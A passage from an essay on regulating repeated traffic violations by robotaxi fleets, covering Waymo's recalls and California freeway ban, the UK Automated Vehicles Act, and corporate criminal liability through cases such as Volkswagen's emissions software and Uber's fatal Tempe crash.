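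A third possibility is to adjust the threshold for mileage, as the DMV can already do to some extent when a driver asks for a hearing. Four points in a year is one point per 3,000 miles for a person who drives 12,000 miles. The same ratio would allow Waymo, which averaged roughly 22 million miles a year in California, about 7,500 points a year before the presumption arose. All the school bus tickets in Austin would fall within that allowance. The ratio also sets the wrong standard, since the state already considers a driver with four points in a year negligent, and few people would accept a fleet that drove only slightly better than that.

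Software updates create a further difficulty. Points make sense for a person because someone who drove badly last spring will probably drive much the same way this autumn, but a new software release may drive differently. If the points expired with each update, a company could clear its record at any time by issuing an update. If they carried over, the DMV might suspend a fleet because of software that no longer ran on any car.

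California still applies points to some of the people involved. Under the 2026 rules, remote operators, who help a car from a distance, must have held a driver's licence for three years and have no negligent-operator points, and the company must remove anyone who stops meeting the requirements. Remote operators can therefore lose their jobs over their driving records, but the software that does most of the driving has no such record.

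The most workable version of this view would assign points to each software release, weighted by the danger of the violation. The DMV can already ask companies for the software version and for every similar incident, so it could compile this record if they answered fully. But a suspension would then apply to software, and the company would end it by showing that a new release had corrected the fault, which is how a regulator deals with a defective product.

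## The second view: treat the repetition as one defect for a regulator to correct

The second view treats the school bus tickets in Austin mainly as symptoms of one or more faults that every car shared. On this view, the law should concentrate on getting those faults out of the software. A regulator may never need to settle the separate question of whether anyone at Waymo deserves blame.

### The case for correction

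When every car shares a fault, a company can apply the same remedy to all of them. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected that the water might be impassable, and slowed down but kept going. That day Waymo barred all 3,791 affected vehicles from driving at times and places where they were more likely to meet a flooded fast road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A traffic court would have considered at most one ticket, and perhaps none, since dangerous driving software doesn't always break a traffic rule.

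A regulator can also act before anyone is injured. A claim for compensation requires an injured person, and the most serious driving offences usually require a victim. The school bus fault led to a recall even though Waymo reported no collisions from it.

The argument that blame slows disclosure comes largely from aviation. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which shares the lessons without naming the pilots. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the fine or licence suspension. People who expect punishment tend to keep quiet, and others then repeat their mistakes. A software company has similar reasons to stay silent, and it holds far more of the evidence than a pilot does.

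The aviation waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, though, and pilots lose it if the agency has found them in violation within the previous five years. A fleet that kept repeating the same violation would soon stop qualifying. Aviation is therefore a better precedent for leniency towards the first report of a fault than towards later ones.

### How a US recall works

US recall law relies more on compulsion than on forgiveness, and it starts from the idea of a safety defect. Federal law defines motor vehicle safety as protecting the public against unreasonable risk of accidents caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. A defect that creates either risk is a safety defect, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

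The leading case concerned pickup trucks whose wheels broke. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if a significant number of units fail in normal operation. "Significant" meant more than trivial, and depended on the failure rate and the part's importance to safety. The government did not have to prove that General Motors had been careless.

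This test suits a fleet better than traffic law does, because it is based on failures across a whole population of vehicles. It still needs some adapting, because only some of the wheels broke. In its recall reports, Waymo put the share of vehicles with the defect at 100%, since every copy of the software is the same. The cars differ in how often they meet the situation that triggers the fault.

A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the flood recall on Friday 24 April, and the company reported it on Friday 1 May, the last permitted day. The deadline runs from the decision, not from the first incident. In the school bus case, Waymo decided on a recall 71 days after the first event it traced to the fault. Courts have held that the duty can also arise when a company should have recognised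 the defect, so a company cannot put off the decision indefinitely.

NHTSA can also start the process. It screens complaints, crash reports and news stories, and may open a preliminary evaluation like the one into Waymo and school buses. If the evidence warrants it, the agency moves on to an engineering analysis, with more testing and demands for data. It can then ask the company for a recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA can make an initial decision, hear the company's case at a public meeting and order a recall, which the company can contest in court. Manufacturers rarely wait for an order, so most recalls are voluntary in that sense.

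The defect report identifies the affected vehicles, describes the defect and the danger, gives a chronology and sets out the remedy. For an ordinary car, the manufacturer must repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price, and must write to the owners.

NHTSA's involvement continues after the remedy. In *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter acknowledging a later Waymo recall, the agency reminded the company that it owed eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones. The reporting lasts about five years, though the update can take two weeks to install. If incidents continue, NHTSA can open a recall query, as it did over Waymo's failed school bus fix. It can then hold a hearing on whether the remedy was adequate and order the company to do more.

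### Recalls that finish before the announcement

When a manufacturer recalls cars it has sold, it announces the recall near the start of the repair process. Owners get a letter, and over the following months some bring their cars in and some never do. Waymo owns its cars and can install a fix as soon as engineers have tested it, so it may file the recall after the cars are fixed, as it did in the recall involving school buses.

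The same thing happened in November 2026, when Waymo recalled its software over how it responded to police officers and other emergency staff directing traffic by hand. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view and a collision followed. Waymo finished the update on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

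A company can also file a recall before any repair exists. Waymo began the flood recall with what it called an interim remedy, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from the danger. NHTSA accepted this for the time being in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), but required an amended report describing the final remedy. So "recall" may refer to a finished software update, a promised one, or a temporary limit on where the cars drive.

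The late filing is still useful because it puts the company's own account of the fault on the public record, starts the years of progress reports, and gives NHTSA a stated remedy to judge later incidents against. Without the December 2025 school bus filing, the agency would have had no recall to query.

### The investigation of Tesla's supervised software

NHTSA has applied the same approach to cars that have a human driver. In October 2025 it opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25012, into about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after reports that the software had run red lights and driven into lanes of oncoming traffic. The driver must supervise this software, so police can ticket the driver for a violation. NHTSA was investigating whether the repeated violations amounted to a defect.

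The investigation began with 58 reported incidents, which involved 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Several happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, where state authorities were able to reproduce the problem and Tesla acted to correct it. A traffic court hearing each driver's case separately would probably have missed this pattern. By December 2025 NHTSA had counted about 80 possible violations, and in January 2026 it gave Tesla until 23 February to answer a long list of questions. At that stage it had not decided whether there was a defect.

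### Permits

Because a permit governs whether a company may use a vehicle, a state can narrow the permit before anyone has identified the defect that a recall would fix.

California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. To get a deployment permit, the company must specify its operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars are designed to drive. According to a letter from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC 2026), which separately regulates the state's robotaxi services, the DMV issues the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and the company needs new approval before expanding its service area. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) includes road type among the conditions. A freeway ban removes one type of road from that domain and leaves the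 rest of the permit in force.

In April 2026, California adopted stricter permit rules. A company must now submit a safety case, an evidence-backed explanation of how the system works that covers at least 14 areas of safety, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. A company testing light vehicles must also drive at least 50,000 miles in each testing phase. The DMV can revoke a permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk" or an "imminent hazard". Covington's lawyers point out that the rules don't define unreasonable risk, which leaves the department considerable discretion.

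The DMV can also impose limits short of revocation. It can cap the size of a fleet or restrict the places, speeds and weather in which the cars operate, as the California DMV explained when it announced the rules. These powers suit software failures, which often occur in particular conditions. If cars misjudge flooded roads, the DMV can restrict them in heavy rain and let them operate as usual in dry weather.

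Local emergency officials have a quicker version of the same power. They can send a company an electronic message that closes an area to its cars, for example around a fire. No more of its cars may then enter, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, which is faster than any official could clear human drivers from the area.

These powers may not last in their present form. The California Teamsters union has threatened legal action against the rules, and some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them. Covington's lawyers also think some of the design requirements may intrude on matters that federal law reserves to NHTSA.

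### The freeway case

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. A year later it had stopped freeway rides everywhere in the United States, after its cars repeatedly drove into roadworks.

In Phoenix, one Waymo on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones that highway authorities had planned. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes.

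The Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo wrote that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first problem resembles the school bus fault, because in both a rule that was sensible in most situations overrode a more important one.

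Waymo's amended report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* of 2 July, describes the remedy. New software recognised freeway construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. The cars began receiving the update on 16 June. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the new software.

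Waymo later reported eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. That makes 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and had a larger fleet by the autumn. As with the school bus fix, only a rate that accounts for the amount of driving could show whether the update helped, but it did not stop the cars from entering closed lanes.

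In the incident that drew the most official attention, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates it to 5 November, but 9 November is more likely because Waymo's filing lists three incidents on that day.

The filmed attempt to pass highway patrol cars happened around the same time, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, slowing the traffic behind them to clear the road ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

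The DMV restricted Waymo's permits effective 11 November. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, said that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering active work zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Groveman said the attempt to pass the traffic break had contributed to the decision, and noted that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections of May. The order covered both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). If it had covered only the deployment permit, Waymo could have kept testing empty cars on the freeways.

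The DMV acted on a record of recurring incidents and a failed correction, and did not have to identify the fault, the software version or a culpable person. Its order put the burden on Waymo to show that it had fixed the problem. Waymo must satisfy the department that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The department has given no date for a decision.

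California's authority ends at the state line, however, and Waymo's cars ran the same software in other states. Waymo offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company announced a nationwide pause on about 17 November, when the DMV's order became public. If the pause began when Waymo announced it, cars that California considered an imminent hazard could still use freeways in three other states for most of a week. NHTSA regulates vehicles nationwide, but it issues no operating permit that it could restrict overnight.

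Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with state officials to resume service. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with 11 closed-lane incidents in under six weeks. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the company kept testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

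On 19 November Waymo filed a second freeway recall, 26E086, together with the one about officers directing traffic. It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet, including both the fifth-generation system and the newer sixth. At the start of December, the cars were still off the freeways and Waymo was working on a final remedy.

Waymo's June recall concerned cars that entered "freeway construction zones", while its November recall concerns closed freeway lanes in unusual circumstances. Engineers may have good reasons to treat these as separate faults with separate fixes, but to a road worker behind the cones they are the same event. A company that defines its defects narrowly can report that it promptly addressed a series of new problems when an outsider would see one problem it has failed to solve.

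### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has designed the most complete system of this type. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines approval of the technology, supervision of its driving and penalties for the company in one scheme, whereas in the United States NHTSA and the states divide that work.

Under the Act, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which takes general responsibility for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle travels with nobody in charge of it, as a robotaxi does, a licensed operator must also oversee those journeys and deal with problems such as breakdowns. A company like Waymo could hold both roles.

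Some vehicles will drive themselves for only part of a trip. The Act calls the person who could take over the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, this person is immune from prosecution for offences arising from how the vehicle drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The immunity ends if the system asks them to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance and must stay fit to drive. Westbrook's scheme would have sent the same ticket to the human operator first.

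If the vehicle does something that would be an offence by a human driver, the Act classes it as a traffic infraction. No one has to be the driver for this purpose, so the police would not face the difficulty they had in San Bruno. The infraction goes to the regulator, which can investigate and has several ways to respond:

- A compliance notice orders the company to take specified steps, for example to stop an infraction from recurring.
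- A redress notice orders it to put right the loss, damage or inconvenience it has caused.
- A monetary penalty fines the company.
- The regulator can also vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation itself.

Redress notices have no real counterpart in the American system. When NHTSA accepts a recall or the DMV restricts a permit, the people the cars endangered or delayed get nothing. Fines fill another gap by letting the regulator penalize a company for past infractions even after the company has corrected the software.

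Most of the Act is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government said it intended to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027 and would bring forward small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026. A call for evidence on the detailed rules, covering authorisation, operator licensing and the use of sanctions, ran from December 2025 to March 2026. Much depends on those rules, including how large the fines can be. The Act's design is carefully worked out, but it has not yet been applied to a fleet that keeps making the same mistake.

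Germany legislated earlier, in 2021. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and the state authorities approve the area where it may operate. German law also requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but who doesn't watch it continuously. The vehicle's keeper must store data about its operation and give it to the authority on request. The supervisor requirement keeps an identifiable person in the system, but human approval does not guarantee a lawful manoeuvre. An identifiable person also gave the wrong answer that sent a Waymo past the bus on East Oltorf Street.

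### Objections to relying on correction

Waymo has twice told NHTSA that every affected car had a remedy, and both times similar incidents followed. This weakens the claim that one fault needs only one remedy, although supporters of the regulatory view can fairly reply that human drivers reoffend too, and that the regulators noticed and stepped in again. A driving model's behaviour depends on many interacting priorities, so engineers may correct the cases they have seen and miss similar ones. Besides a description of the update, a regulator could ask for test results on closures that the engineers had not used to develop it, and for the rate of incidents per encounter before and after.

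Another weakness is that the rate would have to come from the company. Waymo determined the scope of its recalls from its own records and wrote the chronologies itself. In its letter about the June recall, NHTSA asked Waymo to check the agency's summary against the company's records. A company can also leave things out. The robotaxi company Cruise failed to tell NHTSA that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Waymo's reports contain some embarrassing facts, including events that produced no citation, but outsiders supplied some of the most important evidence against it, including the footage from Austin's bus cameras and the video of the traffic break.

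California now requires companies to report system failures, hard braking and miles driven. The British Act goes further and makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator or to provide false information, with an aggravated offence if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Regulators still depend on company data under both measures, but companies take a greater risk if they abuse that dependence. Regulators could check the data against independent records, such as reports from road crews and highway patrols.

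Correction also leaves the question of fault open. In a recall report, the company concedes that a defect existed, but no one rules on whether it should have caught the defect. In the freeway case, Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect empty, though it named the software's two failures elsewhere in the report. The DMV's "imminent hazard" judgment concerned the danger of further driving. No public body has said whether Waymo should have tested its cars more thoroughly on coned-off lanes before it carried passengers on freeways, or whether it was reasonable to resume in June.

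Someone who cares only about future safety may not mind if a regulator corrects the defect without deciding whether the company acted reasonably. Road workers who had cars come through their cones at speed may think they are owed that decision, and other companies could learn from it. Under the aviation scheme, the Federal Aviation Administration may still record a violation when it waives the penalty, which suggests that a regulator can judge a company's conduct without discouraging disclosure. NHTSA or a state could likewise publish a finding on whether the company acted reasonably, and reserve fines for faults that the company hid or let continue.

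The last objection is that restrictions also affect lawful driving. Most of Waymo's freeway trips presumably went nowhere near a construction zone, and the order stopped those too. Passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway now go by slower streets or with a human driver. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall, as the company says, a long ban could even cause some crashes.

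A restriction should therefore be as narrow as the fault allows. The flood recall came close, removing particular places and weather conditions from the service and leaving the rest running. The equivalent for freeways would be to keep the cars away from known closures. Waymo had already adopted such measures after the Phoenix incidents and strengthened them in June, before its cars drove into the closure near Burlingame. By November the DMV had good reason to doubt that Waymo could tell in advance which stretches of freeway were safe for its cars, and without that knowledge the DMV could not have confidently drawn a narrower ban.

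## The third view: prosecute the company

Supporters of prosecution think the people who ran the fleet sometimes deserve a judgment on their conduct, which neither a recall nor a permit restriction provides. For example, a company might know that its cars keep passing stopped school buses and be able to take them off the road at school hours, but keep running them because the rides bring in money. Most people would see the same conduct by a taxi driver as wrongdoing rather than a defect.

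Small fines express little blame, and a large company can treat tickets like those Waymo paid in Austin as a running cost. A conviction labels the conduct a crime. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues that American prosecutors too often negotiate settlements instead of seeking convictions. The company helps to word the settlement, the victims are left out, and "the corporation is never branded a felon", he said in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on the Disappearing Victims of Corporate Crime* (2021). The law firm Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that a conviction can also hurt a company more than the fine does, through lost reputation, closer scrutiny by regulators or exclusion from public contracts.

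Regulators can condemn a company by imposing penalties, and civil courts can sometimes do so by awarding punitive damages. But a criminal conviction carries more weight because it requires proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious crimes, the court must also find a guilty state of mind, and a company has no mind in the ordinary sense.

### How a company acquires a guilty mind

American federal courts solve the problem by attributing employees' intentions to the company. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), railroad managers had given a sugar shipper illegal rebates. The railroad argued that a conviction would in effect punish its innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and attributed the managers' acts and intentions to the railroad.

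This is respondeat superior applied to crime. The prosecutor has to show that an employee committed the offence while doing their job and, as Slaughter and May note, that the employee meant the crime to benefit the company. The employee need not be senior. The Model Penal Code is stricter for most serious crimes, requiring that the board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the offence. Most driving offences come under state law, so the difference could decide a case against a robotaxi company.

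Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports that federal law required for such sums. The trial judge told the jury to add together what the bank's employees knew, so if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew about the reporting duty, the bank counted as knowing both. The appeals court upheld the conviction.

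Collective knowledge could matter a great deal for a fleet. Someone at Waymo paid the Austin tickets, and engineers elsewhere in the company investigated the software. Under *Bank of New England*, a prosecutor might not have to prove that they ever talked to each other. But other courts have been wary of the doctrine, and combining what different employees knew doesn't show that anyone decided to ignore a danger.

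Britain long had a narrower rule. Prosecutors had to show that the company's "directing mind and will", in practice a board member, had committed the crime. In a large company, board members are often far from the decisions that cause harm. Parliament relaxed the test for economic crimes in December 2023, and then for all crimes through section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which came into force on 29 June 2026.

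Under section 250, a company is guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. The head of driving software at a robotaxi company would probably qualify, and perhaps the head of fleet operations too.

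The British rule is now harsher than the American one in one respect, because the manager need not have meant to benefit the company. The company also cannot defend itself by showing that it had good procedures for preventing the crime. It is uncertain how often prosecutors will use section 250. In May 2026 Slaughter and May reported that prosecutors had not yet brought a case under the 2023 version of the rule.

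The manager must still have committed an offence, so section 250 is of little help if everyone acted innocently or if the fault was spread across several teams. For deaths, Britain has a better option in the offence of corporate manslaughter. It depends on gross negligence in how the organisation runs its activities and doesn't require any individual to be guilty, according to the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* (2007). A jury could therefore consider a company's testing, monitoring and release decisions together, without first finding an engineer guilty. However, the offence requires a death, so it would not cover a fleet that had only endangered people.

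### Volkswagen: one hidden program in 590,000 cars

Employee-based rules work well when people write software to break the law. The clearest example is Volkswagen's emissions software, which ran in about 590,000 diesel cars sold in the United States.

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. According to court documents summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), they found that they could not meet the limits with an engine that would attract enough customers, so they used software to recognise the official emissions test, which follows a published pattern of driving. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

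The documents describe what individual managers knew. A head of engine development let the project proceed, knowing that the cars could pass emissions tests only with the cheating software. In 2012, engineers explained the software to two more managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014, Volkswagen refined the software to detect tests partly from the angle of the steering wheel. It sent the new version to cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

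West Virginia University published road tests in 2014 that showed much higher emissions than the official tests. For more than 18 months afterwards, Volkswagen employees gave regulators innocent-sounding technical explanations. In March 2017, the company pleaded guilty (Los Angeles Times, 2017) to three felony counts: conspiracy, obstruction of justice, and importing cars by means of false statements. Volkswagen received a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, paid another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, and accepted three years of probation and an independent monitor. Prosecutors also indicted six executives and employees.

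The case has the structure of a fleet violation because one program repeated the same offence in every car and a software update spread a more effective version. Responsibility was easy to assign because identifiable people had chosen the illegal behaviour, knew its purpose and concealed it.

### When no employee has the guilty mind

Diamantis thinks such cases will become less typical. In a post for Oxford Law Blogs, he notes that respondeat superior defines a company's state of mind through its employees' states of mind. An algorithm is not an employee and has no mental state for a court to attribute to anyone. So when an algorithm takes over a decision, the inquiry into the company's state of mind may end at the outset, even if the company's behaviour looks just as deliberate as before.

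Diamantis accepts that the present rules cover an employee who designs an algorithm to break the law. They may also cover a reckless or negligent designer if the offence requires only recklessness or negligence, but many important corporate offences require purpose or knowledge. In other cases, a system whose behaviour is self-taught causes harm that no one involved could reasonably have foreseen. He worries that companies will automate too early because the law shields them from liability for what their algorithms do.

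Diamantis proposes parity between algorithms and employees. If a company uses an algorithm to do an employee's job, a court should treat the company as having the state of mind it would have had if employees had behaved the same way. The argument draws on a philosophical theory that a person's mind can include tools outside the brain, such as a calculator or a card index, if they help enough with remembering or deciding. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) applies this theory to companies and counts their algorithms as part of the corporate mind, so a court doesn't have to decide whether software can think.

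Diamantis's *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016) proposes that juries infer a company's state of mind as they infer a person's, from its actions and the surrounding circumstances. His *Employed Algorithms* (2022) proposes that a company should answer for the algorithms it substantially controls and substantially benefits from.

### Uber and the death in Tempe

Diamantis's main example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

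The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path.

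The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After that second, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to soften an impact. The system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving.

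The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It traced three contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency. Uber ran its whole test programme this way, and its other test cars presumably had the braking delay too.

The county attorney in Phoenix had previously worked with Uber, so a prosecutor from another county reviewed the case. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) concluded, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).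 Her lawyer told the court that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

Diamantis says that the prosecutor reportedly declined to charge Uber because no individual employee had the state of mind needed for manslaughter. Polk's letter neither confirms nor contradicts this. But Tempe is a less clear-cut example than he suggests, because one Uber employee pleaded guilty to a crime committed at work. The problem may have been attributing her crime to Uber. She was looking at a phone, which did nothing to benefit the company, and under a rule like the Model Penal Code's, a senior manager would have had to authorise or recklessly tolerate her conduct. A prosecutor could have argued that managers tolerated the risk by leaving one person alone to watch an unreliable system, but would have needed evidence of what those managers knew.

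Under Diamantis's proposal, a jury would also have considered the software as if it were a driver. A driver who saw a shape in the road for more than five seconds, couldn't tell what it was, didn't slow down, and then waited another second before reacting might well be criminally negligent, so there would probably have been a case for the jury to decide. The proposal might also have taken some attention off Vasquez, who was the last safeguard in a system she hadn't designed.

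### Would it punish errors nobody could foresee?

Under Diamantis's approach, prosecutors would have to prove that the company controlled the algorithm and benefited from it, and that the algorithm did something the law forbids. They would also have to persuade a jury to infer the necessary state of mind from the pattern of behaviour. Control and benefit would be easy to show for a robotaxi company that develops its own software and sells the rides.

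The inference is much harder. A person who stopped for a school bus and then drove past its extended stop arm would seem to know exactly what they were doing. In autumn 2025, however, Waymo's cars moved off because the software had calculated that they were in the bus's way. A jury might compare the software with a driver who defied the law or with one who was confused, and parity alone doesn't determine which comparison is right. (Whether the software itself can supply evidence of intent is a separate dispute.)

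Prosecution also risks convicting companies that did nothing wrong. Diamantis himself says that algorithms can cause harm when every person involved is innocent. If a court looked only at the pattern of behaviour, it could convict a company over an error that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed. He could answer that American companies are already liable for employees who break company rules, even if the employer had no way of knowing. But in those cases at least one person is guilty. If nobody is, a conviction loses the justification that made prosecution attractive, which is that the company deserves condemnation.

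The proposal would be fairer if prosecutors also had to show that the company knew of the danger or that proper testing would have exposed it. Companies would then not be convicted for unforeseeable errors. But this change would also bring the proposal close to ordinary recklessness and negligence, so it would lose much of its novelty.

Repeated violations narrow the gap that worries Diamantis. When the first Waymo passed a school bus in September 2025, perhaps no employee had a guilty mind. By October, engineers were investigating the pattern, and from then on people were deciding whether the cars should keep driving near school buses. A prosecutor could examine that decision under respondeat superior without any theory about the minds of algorithms.

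A conviction would still be difficult to win. Some states make it a crime to endanger people recklessly even if nobody is hurt, so the lack of collisions would not always rule out a charge. But the prosecutor would have to prove that someone consciously disregarded the risk. Waymo could answer that it was preparing a fix, that untested patches are dangerous too, and that it had reported no collisions. The violation on 1 December, after the fix, would weaken that answer only if people at Waymo already had reason to doubt the fix. Later violations would weaken it more. The gap is therefore narrower for a fleet whose operator has watched the same violation for weeks than for a single sudden disaster, such as the one in Tempe.

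### Measuring what a company knows

If so much depends on what the company knew and when, a court needs some way to decide that. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a formula. It scores how well a company could establish a particular fact, for example that its cars are passing stopped school buses. For each procedure the company could use to find out:

score = 1 / (1 + T/τ) × (1 − ε)

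Here T is the expected time or cost of the procedure, τ is a reference time chosen for the context, and ε is the total probability of error. If finding the records, summarising them and checking the answer can each fail, with independent probabilities a, b and c, then ε = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c). The company's score is that of its best available procedure. The company counts as knowing the fact if its score reaches a threshold, which a court would set according to the stakes.

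Suppose searching a fleet's logs for passed stop arms takes one hour and has a 5% chance of error, and the reference time is one day. The time factor is 0.96 and the accuracy factor is 0.95, which multiply to give a score of about 0.91. If the threshold is 0.8, the company would count as able to know about the violations even if nobody had run the search.

Perrier links the scores to existing legal categories:

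- Actual knowledge: the company ran a reliable check and got the answer.
- Constructive knowledge: the company could have run such a check and reasonably should have.
- Wilful blindness: the company suspected the truth and deliberately avoided a cheap, reliable check.
- Recklessness: the company relied on a system despite evidence that it was unreliable, or without testing it at all.

Perrier illustrates recklessness with a driverless-car company that uses a perception model in snow even though it has validated the model only on sunny days and simulations show a high error rate in winter. The Tempe case is somewhat similar, since Uber tested at night on public roads with software that made no allowance for jaywalkers.

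Perrier tested the formula on two imaginary companies, using a set of 62 invented documents and four legal questions. One company used a slow keyword search, and the other used a faster search by meaning together with a language model. The company with the language model scored 0.83 on each question. The keyword company scored zero on two questions, because its search missed euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing, and 0.63 and 0.62 on the other two. With the threshold at 0.7, the company with the language model counted as knowing the answers to all four questions, and the keyword company counted as knowing none.

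But on those last two questions the old-fashioned company had found the right documents without error. It fell below the threshold only because its search took about six seconds instead of two. The scores imply a reference time of about ten seconds. No court would excuse a company for not knowing something it could have looked up in six seconds, so these settings are wrong for a real trial. This was a toy experiment, and a court could choose a longer reference time, but that choice would then largely determine what a company should have known, which judges now decide.

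The formula is more useful as a list of questions for investigators, such as which searches a company could have run, how long they would have taken, and who decided not to run them. Waymo would score high for many facts about its fleet because it automatically reviews its cars' driving. This gives companies a reason to monitor less, since good monitoring makes a company easier to convict of a knowing violation. Perrier partly answers this problem by treating a persistent failure to build adequate monitoring as negligence.

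### Ford and the 41 days before a crash

Proof that a company knew about a danger may still not be enough to convict it, as Ford's trial over the Pinto illustrates. On 10 August 1978, a van hit a 1973 Ford Pinto from behind in Indiana. The car caught fire, and three teenagers, Judy, Lyn and Donna Ulrich, died of their burns. A grand jury indicted Ford on three counts of reckless homicide. The charges relied on a 1977 Indiana law that allowed prosecutors to charge corporations, according to the Fulton County Post's *Landmark 1980 trial against Ford put Winamac in spotlight*.

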